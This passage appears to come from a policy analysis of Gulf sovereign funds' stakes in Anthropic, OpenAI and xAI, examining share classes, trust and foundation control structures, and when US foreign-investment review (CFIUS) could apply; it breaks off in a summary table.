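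The investors' interests also go beyond the share price. The day after Anthropic's shares began trading, Fitzgerald (2026) reported in *Abu Dhabi's MGX emerges as major winner in Anthropic IPO* that a UAE delegation was seeking closer engagement with American firms. This suggests that Abu Dhabi sees its AI investments as part of a wider relationship with the United States, and a "purely financial" stake may be hard to keep separate from that relationship. Such outreach is ordinary commercial diplomacy, however, and does not show that the delegation wanted anything from Anthropic.

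### Are data centres the greater danger?

This is the best supported part of Amodei's argument. A government with a lab's chips on its territory could seize them, cut off their electricity or try to steal the models stored there, none of which it could do just by owning 2% of the company.

Amodei's limit concerned where data centres are located, but a Gulf investor can also own data centres elsewhere. In October 2025 MGX joined a consortium that agreed to buy Aligned Data Centres, a large infrastructure provider, in a deal worth an estimated $40 billion, according to The National (2026). Data centres in the United States would remain under American law, which removes most of the danger of seizure, but their owner would still have something that labs need.

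Amodei considered selling Claude in the region a "pure positive" as long as Anthropic built no data centres there and enforced its acceptable use policy, which sets out what customers may do with the model. A lab might find it awkward to enforce that policy against a ministry of a government that owns shares in the lab. His message, as reported, includes no plan for that situation.

Amodei was right to call enriching dictators a real downside, but the money probably doesn't change what Abu Dhabi's rulers can afford to do. MGX's paper gain is about $20 billion, much more than seemed likely in July 2025. Abu Dhabi's sovereign funds manage more than $1.5 trillion, so the gain adds little more than 1% to the emirate's wealth.

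### The Intercept's criticism

On 14 May 2026 Anthropic published *2028*, a policy paper on competition with China. Its summary opens with the sentence "Democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead in AI development and deployment." About two weeks later the company announced the funding round in which MGX increased its stake.

*Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI* (Biddle, 2026), an article in the American investigative news site The Intercept, accused Anthropic of a double standard. Biddle wrote that the company condemned the Chinese Communist Party for censorship and repression but did not mention that Abu Dhabi's rulers, whom he also called repressive, own part of it. In his view, this makes Anthropic as "calculating and ethically flexible" as its competitors. Anthropic declined to comment, and MGX, an Abu Dhabi state investment firm, did not reply.

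Anthropic could have pointed to its stated reason for focusing on China. The paper describes the Chinese Communist Party as the regime most able to use frontier AI to entrench authoritarian rule, and notes that only China and the United States have well-resourced labs near the frontier. Its argument is also about where the best models are built and under whose laws, and a foreign shareholder with a small stake changes neither. Anthropic had also named MGX in its February announcement, so Biddle's statement that the Abu Dhabi stake is "seldom publicly acknowledged" is not quite fair.

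Other passages are harder to defend. Anthropic wrote that its concerns extend to "any powerful authoritarian political systems with access to frontier AI systems", not just to China. It also listed a "colossal capital advantage from revenues and financing" among the strengths of American labs, without mentioning that some of the financing came from autocracies. Critics are right that Anthropic should have disclosed this, because readers deciding whether to trust its policy advice would want to know. But they offer no evidence that MGX influenced the paper or anything else Anthropic did.

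### Altman's and Musk's reasons

Altman's warning appeared in the Washington Post under the headline "Who will control the future of AI?" He presented a choice between a democratic vision of AI, led by the United States and its allies, and an authoritarian one, and wrote that there was no third option. He also asked the US government to clarify how it would apply its export controls and foreign investment rules to building AI systems around the world.

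Altman gives two reasons for working with the Gulf. The first is scale. In February 2024 he wrote on X that the world needed more chip factories, energy and data centres than anyone was planning to build, and Gulf states had money and energy to offer. The second is that these partnerships strengthen the American side. When the White House defended its AI agreements with the UAE and Saudi Arabia in May 2025, he replied on X that the agreements were "extremely smart" and that the critics were naive.

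This is close to the opposite of Amodei's position, because it welcomes the data centres he regarded as the main danger. It also changes what Altman's original choice was about. The UAE is a closed autocracy aligned with the United States, so it can belong to the democratic camp only if membership depends on alliances rather than on how a country is governed. Altman may well think that alliances matter more, and many diplomats would agree, but he warned in his article about governments that use AI to cement their own power, and an ally can do that too. These statements also concern infrastructure and diplomacy, and do little to explain why MGX should own part of OpenAI.

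Musk has given even less explanation. When xAI raised money in December 2024 and early 2026, it said the funds would pay for computing infrastructure, products and research, which would be true of any investor's money. QIA invested in xAI in September 2025. That month, after CNBC reported that xAI was raising $10 billion, Musk called the story "fake news" and wrote that the company was not raising any capital.

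Musk is also less exposed to the charge of hypocrisy, because foreign autocracies have not been central to his warnings about AI. His best-known worry about concentrated power was about a rival, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. In a 2017 email that later emerged in litigation, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote that Musk feared Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship", meaning that whoever controlled the first AI with general human-level abilities could rule through it. Sutskever objected that Musk's own plans for OpenAI would let Musk do the same. Neither concern was about who should be allowed to hold a minority stake.

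### Does Gulf money in American labs keep it from China?

American officials defend Gulf investment on grounds that do not depend on the labs' motives. *Nvidia in the Gulf* (Colin Powers, 2026) describes President Trump's approach as more transactional than Joe Biden's. Trump scrapped Biden's main framework for controlling chip exports on the day he landed in Riyadh with technology executives in May 2025. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, argued that the resulting agreements should be judged by whether China wished it had made them, and he was sure that it did. On this view, Gulf states would take their money and business to Beijing if Washington turned them away.

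For shares, the argument is that each dollar a Gulf fund invests in OpenAI or Anthropic is a dollar that no Chinese lab receives. Part of Anthropic's analysis supports this. The company wrote that Chinese labs lack the revenue, capital and chips to compete, and that some Chinese firms get around export controls by training models in data centres in Southeast Asia. Gulf money could pay for more of this overseas training.

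A fund that buys shares in an American lab can still buy shares in a Chinese one. In 2024 the Financial Times reported that Prosperity7, a venture fund belonging to the Saudi state oil company Aramco, had invested in Zhipu AI, one of China's leading developers. Saudi investors bought into xAI later the same year. Gulf states have enough money to invest in both countries' labs, and a state unsure which country will lead in AI has a good reason to do so. Anthropic also maintains that Chinese labs are held back mainly by a lack of chips, which would make a lack of money the smaller problem.

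The defence would be stronger if the investor had to promise to stay out of Chinese AI as a condition of buying in. Washington would need a way to check that the investor kept the promise. Without one, a share purchase shows only that a Gulf fund wants to invest in American labs, perhaps alongside others.

Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, propose a different source of funds. They argue that no democracy can build the world's AI infrastructure alone, and that democracies should form a coalition to pool their capital markets, electricity, sites and supply chains. Such a coalition could make it easier for a lab to refuse a Gulf fund in a private round. Once a lab had listed on a stock exchange, though, the fund could still buy its shares, as anyone can.

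## What rights do the shares carry, and who holds the deciding votes?

Anthropic's shares now trade on Nasdaq, but investors cannot buy a majority of the votes there because the seven founders hold a single special share that carries more votes than all the ordinary shares combined. OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, keep the deciding votes from outside investors by other means. A Gulf fund's shares in these companies are therefore mostly a claim on profits. Any further say in how they are run would have to come from privately negotiated rights or from one of a few situations in which ordinary votes could start to matter.

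### Rights an investor can negotiate

Investors in a private round usually receive preferred shares. If the company closes or is sold cheaply, holders of these shares get their money back before ordinary shareholders receive anything. Preferred shares also tend to carry other rights that ordinary shares lack. Some of these rights are in the company's charter, which a Delaware company files with the state and anyone can order. Others are in contracts that a private company can keep confidential.

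| Right | What it lets the investor do | After a stock market listing |
|---|---|---|
| Votes | Help elect directors and approve mergers or charter changes | Continue, if the investor's class of share carries them |
| Board seat | Choose a director, who votes on the company's main decisions | The right to fill the seat usually ends, though the director may stay |
| Board observer | Send someone to board meetings who can listen and read the papers but not vote | Usually ends |
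| Veto | Block listed actions, such as issuing new shares or selling the company | Usually ends |
| Information rights | Receive accounts, budgets and sometimes answers to questions | Usually end |
| Right to join later rounds | Buy enough new shares to keep the same percentage | Usually ends |
| Side letter | Whatever the company and that one investor agree | Depends on the wording |

Most of these rights end when the company goes public, because the preferred shares normally convert into common shares. After that, a large early investor gets the same quarterly reports as everyone else.

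Information may be more useful to a state than votes. A board observer hears about unreleased models, security failures and negotiations with governments, and the lab's charter need not mention the observer. Directors must by law act for the company and all its shareholders, whichever investor chose them, but observers have no such duty. Usually only a confidentiality agreement limits what they pass on. Under such an agreement, an observer from MGX would have to keep a lab's secrets from the firm's own chairman, who is the UAE's national security adviser.

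A veto can also give a small group of investors much more power than their votes do. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, reports that before Anthropic's listing, the holders of its voting preferred shares elected one director, Yasmin Razavi. Under earlier versions of the charter, an unpublished list of decisions needed approval from either 61% of the directors or the director elected by the preferred shareholders. Three votes on a five-member board make 60%, so a bare majority would have fallen just short on those matters unless it included the investors' director. The charter no longer contained that rule by September 2026.

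### What have the Gulf investors obtained?

No public document shows a Gulf fund with a board seat, an observer, a veto or a side letter at any of the three labs. This is good evidence that the funds have no board seats, because labs name their directors. In early October 2026, Anthropic's directors were Dario and Daniela Amodei, Razavi, Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, former White House official Chris Liddell and Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan, with one seat empty. The lack of documents is much weaker evidence against observers and side letters, which companies rarely announce.

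Anthropic's listing has made its arrangements easier to judge, because the company published 33 exhibits with its registration statement. They include the investors' rights agreement, a stockholders' agreement and the agreements that govern the Trust and the founders' voting share. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reviewed the exhibits and described financing contracts with Amazon, Google and Broadcom, but none with a Gulf fund. American rules require a company going public to file the contracts that matter most to investors, and a contract that let a foreign state block Anthropic's decisions would be hard to leave out. A letter promising MGX an extra briefing might not be important enough to file, but if one existed, it may well have ended with the listing.

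Privately negotiated rights could matter most at OpenAI, because it has not listed and any that MGX secured in its six purchases may still be in force. If OpenAI goes ahead with its listing in 2027, it will have to disclose much more about its investors' rights.

The merger turned the Gulf investors' xAI shares into shares in SpaceX, which has since listed. Any rights to information from xAI, or to a say in its next funding round, would normally have ended or needed renegotiating at the merger. HUMAIN invested enough in xAI's last round to ask for something in return, but its stake of about 0.23% in the listed SpaceX gives it much less bargaining power.

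### Anthropic's five classes of share

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. Its purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, sets out five classes of stock and separates voting rights from rights to profits.

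| Class | Who has it | What it can vote on | Share of profits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | General matters, one vote per share, up to 49.9% in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| F | The seven founders, through a company they own together | General matters, always with 50.1% of the vote | No |
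| E | Employees other than the founders | A few specified matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | The election and removal of four of the seven directors | No |

Classes A and F share the "general vote", which covers most matters that shareholders decide, including shareholder proposals and the election of the three directors whom the Trust does not choose. Issuing more Class A shares cannot dilute Class F, as Lichtenberg notes, so the founders keep 50.1% of the general vote however much stock Anthropic sells. They would keep it even if they gave away nearly all their own Class A shares.

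The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, has had the right to elect four directors since February 2026, according to Zinner, though one of the four seats has an additional approval requirement. One of the Trust's five trustee positions was vacant when Anthropic filed its final prospectus in November. Trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew indefinitely, and appoint new trustees by majority vote after notifying the board's nominating committee. The four in office are Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist.

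The founders' share was introduced with the listing. Anthropic asked its existing shareholders to approve it in September, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. If MGX and QIA had voting shares at the time, the vote on whether to give the founders a permanent majority was probably the most consequential they will ever have at Anthropic.

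### What would 2% of Anthropic buy?

Consider a fund with 2% of Anthropic's roughly 13.3 billion existing shares. That is 266 million shares, which would have cost about $22 billion at the listing price and is within the range estimated for MGX. If they are all Class A, then:

share of the general vote = 49.9% × (the fund's Class A shares ÷ all Class A shares)

Amazon's and Google's shares are Class N, which leaves at most 9.6 billion Class A shares. The Gulf fund would hold 2.8% of those, and therefore 1.4% of the general vote. The number of Class A shares is probably smaller, because Anthropic put 846.8 million Class N shares into a fund for donations and other public benefit work, and the technology companies other than Google that bought privately alongside the listing received roughly 190 million more, if they paid the listing price. Subtracting both leaves about 8.5 billion Class A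 shares, which would raise the Gulf fund's vote to 1.6%.

This share of the vote is not enough to elect anyone. The founders have enough votes to fill all three seats in the general vote, and the fund has no vote on the other four. All Class A shares combined carry 49.9% of the general vote, so the fund would lose even if every other Class A shareholder sided with it. The founders also own about 240 million Class A shares each, which together add another nine or ten percentage points and give them nearly 60% of the general vote when they vote together.

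If the fund's shares are Class N, it has no vote except where one is "required by law." That exception is narrow. Delaware law generally lets a class of shares vote on a charter change that would harm that class in particular. A Class N holder could use such a vote to protect the value of its shares, but not to choose a director or stop a product.

Class N shares generally convert to Class A when their holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer, so a Gulf fund could gain votes by buying a partner's non-voting shares. But even Google's entire stake, which would cost nearly $150 billion at the listing price, would give the fund only 8% or 9% of the general vote.

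### Which class do MGX and QIA have?

MGX holds at least some Class A shares, because it bought shares in Anthropic's public offering, which included only Class A. The class of its earlier shares, and of QIA's, is not public. Anthropic describes the holders of Class N as "primarily strategic business partners", and the companies it names in that class supply it with chips or computing capacity. MGX invests in data centres but came to Anthropic as a financial investor, and QIA is an ordinary sovereign fund, so MGX's earlier shares and QIA's shares are more likely to be Class A.

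Anthropic could have asked a Gulf fund to accept non-voting shares as a condition of investing, which would have fitted Amodei's aim of a "purely financial" investment. If it did, it missed an opportunity by not announcing it, because that would be the simplest reply to critics such as The Intercept. The difference in power is slight, since Class A shares would give a 2% holder at most about 1.6% of the votes, and the founders already have enough votes to decide the outcome.

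### When could Class A votes count?

Lichtenberg reports that if a majority of the founders cannot agree on how to vote the Class F share, its votes follow the split among the Class A votes, which would then decide the matter. When all seven founders vote yes or no, at least four are always on one side, so a deadlock would require an abstention, a departure that left an even number of founders, or a choice between more than two options.

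If the founders deadlocked, the 2% fund's voting weight would roughly double, to about 3%. The founders' own Class A shares make up roughly 17% to 20% of the class, but they would presumably not all vote the same way, so the fund's 3% could decide a close vote. A foreign state would have to wait for such a disagreement, which would be rare, and could not choose its subject. If the founders disagreed over selling the company, the board would normally have to approve the sale first, and the Trust elects most of the board.

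The other exception is slower but would last. The founders' share disappears once their joint company has had fewer than three of them for 90 days, so at least five must leave or die. Class A would then control the whole general vote and elect three directors. Anthropic's board would also divide into three groups of similar size with three-year terms, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report published by KSL. Companies once used such staggered boards to slow hostile takeovers, because a buyer has to win elections in successive years to replace the whole board.

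A buyer would need more than half of the Class A shares to be sure of winning those elections. That would cost between $350 billion and $400 billion at the listing price, though a smaller stake would be enough in practice because many shareholders do not vote. Abu Dhabi's sovereign funds, with more than $1.5 trillion, could in principle afford it. They would then elect three of the seven directors, while the Trust would still elect the other four. A purchase that large would also be impossible to hide from the American government.

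If the founders left, the Trust would therefore gain more importance than the shareholders would. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the newsletter writer Mowshowitz (2026) expects the founders to run Anthropic indefinitely and the Trust to take over once enough of them have gone. Whether outside shareholders could ever gain control depends mainly on how secure the Trust is.

### Who can overrule the Trust?

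*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes three ways to change the Trust. The trustees and the stockholders could agree on an amendment. The trustees and the directors could also agree on one, but only until the Trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board. Finally, a supermajority of stockholders could change the Trust without the trustees' consent, as "a kind of failsafe".

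Investors might have used that failsafe to remove the main obstacle to their own control. A Gulf fund with voting shares could have been part of the supermajority, but only a small part. In 2024 the site AI Lab Watch ordered Anthropic's charter from the State of Delaware to find out how easy this would be. The resulting post, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, reported that changing the charter's provisions on the Trust also required the votes of at least 75% of the board. The board then had five members, so a change needed four votes, and the Trust's directors could block it once the Trust had elected two. But the trust agreement, a separate contract, was still secret. The post suggested that most of the stockholders' power over the Trust probably came from that agreement, and argued that nobody could assess the failsafe without knowing the size of the supermajority and who controlled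 the voting shares.

By September 2026 the charter gave shareholders no way to bypass the trustees. It had a procedure for converting the Trust's special stock into ordinary shares, but loops found that this required both the Trust's consent and supermajorities of several classes of stock. He concluded that any mechanism for dismantling the Trust had to be in the trust agreement. Anthropic published that agreement the following month as an exhibit to its registration statement.

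Mowshowitz concluded from the October filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Employees' Class E stock therefore matters more than its limited votes suggest. Before the filing, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) had reported that Anthropic planned to give staff tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues. To remove the Trust, the founders would have to persuade employees, many of whom joined because of the company's stated mission.

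A foreign investor has almost no way to influence this arrangement. It cannot buy Class E stock, which goes only to employees, and employees who join a competitor lose theirs, Rijo reports. A Gulf AI company would therefore not gain votes by hiring Anthropic's staff. Ordinary shareholders could not win a general vote against the Trust without the founders, who hold more than half of that vote. MGX could at most support a campaign that the founders had already joined.

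Anthropic also planned for someone with no commitment to its mission obtaining the Trust's stock. The directors would still have to follow the charter's provisions on public benefit, according to KSL. This is a weaker protection than the vote itself, because a new majority could interpret "long-term benefit of humanity" loosely, and a court would probably be slow to second-guess it.

### Doubts about the Trust

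Critics have doubted the Trust's strength since long before the listing, partly because of secrecy. On 22 October 2026, four days before Anthropic published its filing, a Wall Street Journal article still complained that the Trust could fill board seats and block important decisions under undisclosed terms. Bilanz published the article in German as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026). The filing addresses much of that complaint.

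The Trust has been slow to use its powers, which is a more serious problem. It planned to elect its first director in September 2023, but Anthropic did not announce the choice, Jay Kreps, until May 2024. At the end of 2024, AI Lab Watch was still complaining that the Trust had not replaced two trustees who had left. According to loops, Kreps resigned in May 2026 and the Trust had not filled his seat by 7 October.

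Because the Trust was slow to fill that vacancy, it lost the board majority it exists to hold. The board had three directors elected by the Trust and three elected by shareholders, and under the charter at the time the chief executive broke ties. For at least four months, Dario Amodei and the two other shareholder-elected directors could therefore have outvoted the Trust's three, though there is no sign that they did.

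Mowshowitz describes the Trust as a body for good governance and not for AI safety, and the four trustees' backgrounds fit that description. One leads a health charity, one leads a security think tank, one was a central banker and one is a physicist. These backgrounds may not be a disadvantage in resisting a foreign government. Fontaine works on national security, and Stubbs belongs to a group of scientists that advises the American government on it. Trustees like these seem more likely than a board of machine learning researchers to notice a foreign influence campaign.

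Anthropic's trustees have no financial interest in the company, but a state could try to influence them in other ways. Shah and Fontaine run nonprofits that depend on outside funding, and a state could try to win their goodwill by donating to those nonprofits. Nothing suggests that any Gulf government has tried this at Anthropic, but a rule about shares would not cover it.

If the Trust turned out to be weak, the founders would gain most. A weak Trust would therefore be a good reason to worry about whether anyone can check Amodei and his colleagues, but not about MGX unless the founders came to depend on a Gulf investor.

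### OpenAI's Foundation

OpenAI's shareholders have less formal say over the board than Anthropic's do. In October 2025 the company finished restructuring its business into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation appoints all of OpenAI Group's directors and can replace them at any time, so MGX gets no vote on who runs the company, however many shares it buys.

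When OpenAI announced the restructuring, the Foundation owned about 26% of the company and Microsoft about 27%. The Foundation also held a warrant for more shares if OpenAI's value rose far enough over the following years. If the Foundation neither bought nor sold shares in the March 2026 round, its stake fell to about 22%. Its power to appoint directors doesn't depend on that percentage, so a later round in which MGX bought more would reduce the Foundation's share of the profits but not its control.

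OpenAI had to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware and California before it could restructure, because they supervise charities in the states where it is incorporated and based. OpenAI promised them that the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can stop the release of a model. It also promised that OpenAI Group's directors will consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security questions. OpenAI must also give Delaware's attorney general advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

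These promises help protect against pressure from a foreign shareholder because someone outside the company can enforce them. If MGX pressed OpenAI to release a model early and the directors agreed for the sake of the next funding round, they would be breaking an undertaking to a public official, who could sue after finding out. The undertakings also don't cover everything a foreign state might want to influence. Decisions about where to build a data centre or which government to serve first need not count as safety questions.

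The Foundation's formal power is also the only one of the three that has faced a real test, in an earlier form, and it failed. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board fired Sam Altman. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft (Fortune, 2026), and the board had to take him back. Three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. The directors had the legal right to dismiss him, but they could not run the company without its staff, and Microsoft, a large investor, was ready to hire them.

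The 2025 undertakings make the Foundation's duties clearer but do not change that problem. Anthropic's Trust has the same problem, although Anthropic has at least given its employees a formal part in overruling the trustees. In the 2023 crisis, Altman and OpenAI's employees mattered more than the board did, so the legal controller of a lab may not be the person a foreign state needs to persuade.

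### Musk's votes in SpaceX

Since xAI merged with SpaceX, a shareholder who wanted to change xAI's direction would have to do so through SpaceX, where Elon Musk has most of the votes. In an earlier filing with the Federal Communications Commission, SpaceX reported that he owned about 42% of its shares but controlled about 79% of the votes, because some shares carry more votes than others.

The merger and the listing both added shares, but they are very unlikely to have cost him his majority. SpaceX made up about $1 trillion of the combined company's $1.25 trillion value, so former xAI shareholders received about a fifth of it. The listing then sold about 4%. Suppose that Musk received none of the new shares, although he was himself a large owner of xAI, and that each new share carried as many votes as the average old one. His portion would then be:

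79% × 0.80 × 0.96 ≈ 61%

The true figure is almost certainly higher. Musk would fall below half only if SpaceX issued many more shares with extra votes to other people, or if he gave up some of his own.

Musk can decide SpaceX's elections alone, so HUMAIN's 0.23% could not affect the outcome, even if every Gulf investor in SpaceX voted together. SpaceX also has no independent body, like Anthropic's Trust or OpenAI's Foundation, meant to put a public mission ahead of the owner's wishes. Its directors have the ordinary legal duties to the company and its shareholders, but Musk can choose them.

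### Whom would a foreign state have to win over?

To gain control of Anthropic, a state would have to persuade several people who do not answer to one another. Three of the four current trustees could choose a majority of the board as seats came open, and four of the seven founders could choose the rest. If the trustees began to favour a foreign investor, the founders and employees could overrule them. If the founders began to favour one, the Trust's directors could outvote the founders' directors, as long as the Trust had filled its seats. The state would therefore need to win over people in both groups without any of them reporting it.

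To control OpenAI formally, a state would need a majority of the Foundation's directors, and two attorneys general oversee the Foundation. The board is small and its members choose their own successors, so a state that gained a majority might keep it for a long time. But since the board fired Altman in 2023 and then reinstated him, a foreign government would probably approach him first. He has publicly supported the American agreements with the UAE and Saudi Arabia, and he leads the fundraising that has brought repeat investment from MGX.

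At SpaceX, an investor would only need to persuade Musk. This makes xAI the most exposed of the three labs to one person's change of mind, but also the hardest to influence if he refuses, because no board or coalition of shareholders could overrule him. He has less need to please a particular fund than the other labs' leaders do, because he raised $75 billion from the public in a single offering. But he also runs other companies that seek customers, licences and capital abroad, and a government could offer him something through one of them that is unrelated to its SpaceX shares.

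## When can the US government review or block a stake?

The US government can block a foreign investment or make the buyer sell, but for a small stake this power depends on the rights that come with the shares. If a Gulf fund buys 2% of a lab with only ordinary voting rights, officials cannot review the purchase. If the fund can also send an observer to board meetings, they probably can review it. The government's power over MGX's and QIA's purchases therefore depended on terms the funds negotiated in private.

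The power comes from section 721 of the Defense Production Act. Congress added the section in 1988, after the Japanese company Fujitsu tried to buy the American chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor. Fujitsu withdrew after political opposition, but the deal's opponents complained that no law would have let the government stop it, as Abdelhady recounts in *Nippon U.S. Steel Test Presidential Power to Block Investment*. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments chaired by the Treasury secretary, reviews deals under this law, and the president can suspend or prohibit them.

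Until 2018 CFIUS could review an investment only if it might give a foreigner control of the company. Congress then extended the law to some smaller stakes in companies with sensitive technology, infrastructure or data. The Treasury's rules are in Part 800 of title 31 of the Code of Federal Regulations.

### Is the investor a foreign person?

The rules reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Title 31* define a foreign person as a foreign government, citizen or company, or any business that one of these controls. All the Gulf investors in the labs fit this definition. MGX could not avoid the rules by buying through an American subsidiary, because it would control the subsidiary. It also could not pay an American to hold the shares for it, because CFIUS can review any arrangement designed to evade the law.

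Investors from the four "excepted foreign states" (Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom) are exempt from the rules on smaller stakes if their owners and directors meet certain conditions. Neither Norway nor any Gulf state is on the list, so Norway's oil fund faces the same tests as QIA at this stage, even though Norway is a democracy.

### Does the stake give legal control?

For CFIUS, control is the power to "determine, direct, or decide important matters" at a company, whether or not the investor uses that power. Important matters include selling major assets, closing research facilities, approving the budget, ending significant contracts and dismissing senior managers. The investor does not need a majority of the votes, as these examples from eCFR's *Control*, part of the government's online edition of its regulations, show:

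| Foreign investor's stake | Rights that come with it | Legal control? |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | Can terminate the company's significant contracts | Yes |
| 9% | Can veto important matters, including the dismissal of senior executives | Yes |
| 13% | Chooses one of seven directors | No |
| 20% | Has permanently agreed not to exercise control | No |

Some common protections for small shareholders do not count as control by themselves, such as the right to block a sale of all the company's assets or to buy enough new shares in later funding rounds to keep the same percentage stake. MGX could have had both rights at OpenAI without controlling it in this sense.

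When several foreign investors own shares, CFIUS considers whether they belong to the same government or have agreed to act together. It could count MGX's Anthropic shares together with any that Mubadala still owns. It would have less reason to add QIA's shares to MGX's, since Qatar and Abu Dhabi have separate governments and are often rivals. Even if the Gulf investors acted together, they would be far from controlling Anthropic, where the founders have 50.1% of the general vote.

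A purchase that leaves a foreign investor with 10% or less of the votes does not count as a control transaction if it was made "solely for the purpose of passive investment". To meet that test, the investor must have no intention of exercising control, no special rights and no purpose beyond the investment itself. QIA's description of itself as an "engaged and active shareholder" fits this test poorly, and so might MGX's interest in bringing data centres to Abu Dhabi. But a fund that fails the test only loses an exemption. CFIUS would still have to find that the fund could control the lab, and 2% of the votes would not be enough.

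### When can CFIUS review a stake that gives no control?

The 2018 amendment matters more for the Gulf stakes, because none of them comes close to control. It applies to a TID US business, meaning one that deals in critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. CFIUS can review a stake of any size in such a business if it gives the foreign investor at least one of the following:

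- access to non-public technical information about critical technology or infrastructure
- a board seat, a board observer or the right to nominate a director
- involvement in significant decisions about the company's critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive data, other than by voting shares

Under the regulations, financial information does not count as technical information. In one example, a fund learns when a company has finished a prototype but receives no technical details, and this does not bring the fund's stake under review. A Gulf fund could similarly see a lab's revenue and computing costs without that access bringing its stake under review.

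Involvement, by contrast, has a broad definition that covers the "right or ability to participate, whether or not exercised", and includes giving advice to whoever makes the decision. The relevant decisions include where a company does its research, how it protects its technology and which strategic partners it chooses. If a side letter entitled MGX to be consulted before a lab changed its security arrangements, that might count as involvement, even though MGX could not overrule the lab.

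It is less clear whether this definition covers the "soft power" that worried Amodei, because an investor whose wishes an executive anticipates may not have taken part in any decision. The regulations require the investor's involvement to come from the investment itself. On the most natural reading, a lab's hope for further investment does not meet that requirement, so CFIUS would have no power over the kind of influence Amodei thought most likely.

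New rights can also bring a fund's existing stake under review, even if the fund buys no more shares. For example, CFIUS could review the change if a lab gave a Gulf shareholder a board seat.

### Are the labs TID US businesses?

The regulations list the types of infrastructure that count, such as internet exchange points and large oil pipelines. They do not list AI models, and they cover data centres only in special cases, such as those at undersea cable landing points. OpenAI and Anthropic are therefore unlikely to qualify through infrastructure. SpaceX very probably qualifies, because the list includes satellite systems that directly serve the Defense Department.

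The data test is easier for a lab to meet. A company qualifies if, at any point in the past twelve months, it held or collected certain kinds of identifiable data on more than a million people, including some US citizens. These kinds include health information and some financial and location data. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, and many of them ask about their illnesses through accounts tied to an email address. OpenAI almost certainly holds such data on more than a million people, and Anthropic very likely does too.

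Ordinary chatbot conversations may not count unless they contain such information. The regulations cover private messages only if a primary purpose of the service is to let users communicate with third parties, and people mostly use a chatbot to talk to the chatbot itself. If a lab adapts its products for American security agencies, any amount of the listed data is enough, even if it covers fewer than a million people, as long as some of it concerns US citizens. OpenAI and Anthropic have both offered versions of their models for government use, which gives CFIUS another reason to treat them as TID businesses.

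The technology test depends on export controls, the rules about what American companies may send abroad. eCFR's *Critical technologies* includes weapons, as well as goods that the Commerce Department controls for particular reasons. One of those reasons is regional stability, because some exports could upset a region's military balance. SpaceX meets the test because the government controls the export of rockets as military technology.

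For the other labs, the most important question was whether their model weights counted. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration put the weights of the most advanced closed models on the control list. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the control set the threshold at 10²⁶ computing operations in training. It exempted open-weight models, which anyone can download, and closed models less powerful than the best open ones.

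The control's legal status then became confusing, because the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule but left it in the regulations. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office, examined that announcement a year later. The law firm Pillsbury advised afterwards that the rule remained legally in effect and that companies should still check whether their weights fell under it. Commerce formally removed the entry for model weights on 19 November 2026, as Morrison Foerster reported in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

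The delay could matter for the Gulf stakes because what counts as critical technology generally depends on the rules in force when the parties sign a binding agreement. The weights entry was still in the regulations when QIA and MGX made all their known private purchases of Anthropic stakes, from September 2025 to May 2026, and when MGX bought into OpenAI in March 2026. If one of those purchases came with an observer seat, the fund may have had a legal duty to report that purchase. A lab's lawyers could have argued that an unenforced control did not count, but relying on that argument would have been risky.

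Removing the entry also narrowed what CFIUS can review. The rule on technical information applies only to critical technology and infrastructure. If Anthropic shared unpublished training methods that involved no other controlled technology with a foreign shareholder, that access would no longer bring the stake under review. The stake would come under review only if the shareholder had a board seat, an observer or a say over personal data. This is strange, because training methods are among the most valuable things a foreign state could get from a lab.

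Commerce can bring controls back quickly. In June 2026 it restricted exports of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the government's concerns (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Commerce lifted the restrictions on 30 June (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Commerce can require a company to get an export licence without adding anything to the control list, so whether the two models counted as critical technologies while they were restricted depends on which legal power it used.

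OpenAI probably qualifies whether or not model weights are controlled, because it has been designing its own AI chips with Broadcom. The most advanced AI chips are on the control list, and designing a controlled item is enough to qualify. Anthropic's position is less certain. It might qualify through a more ordinary item, such as encryption software, but the data test is a firmer basis.

| Lab | Critical technology | Infrastructure | Personal data |
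|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Probably, through chip design | Unlikely | Almost certainly |
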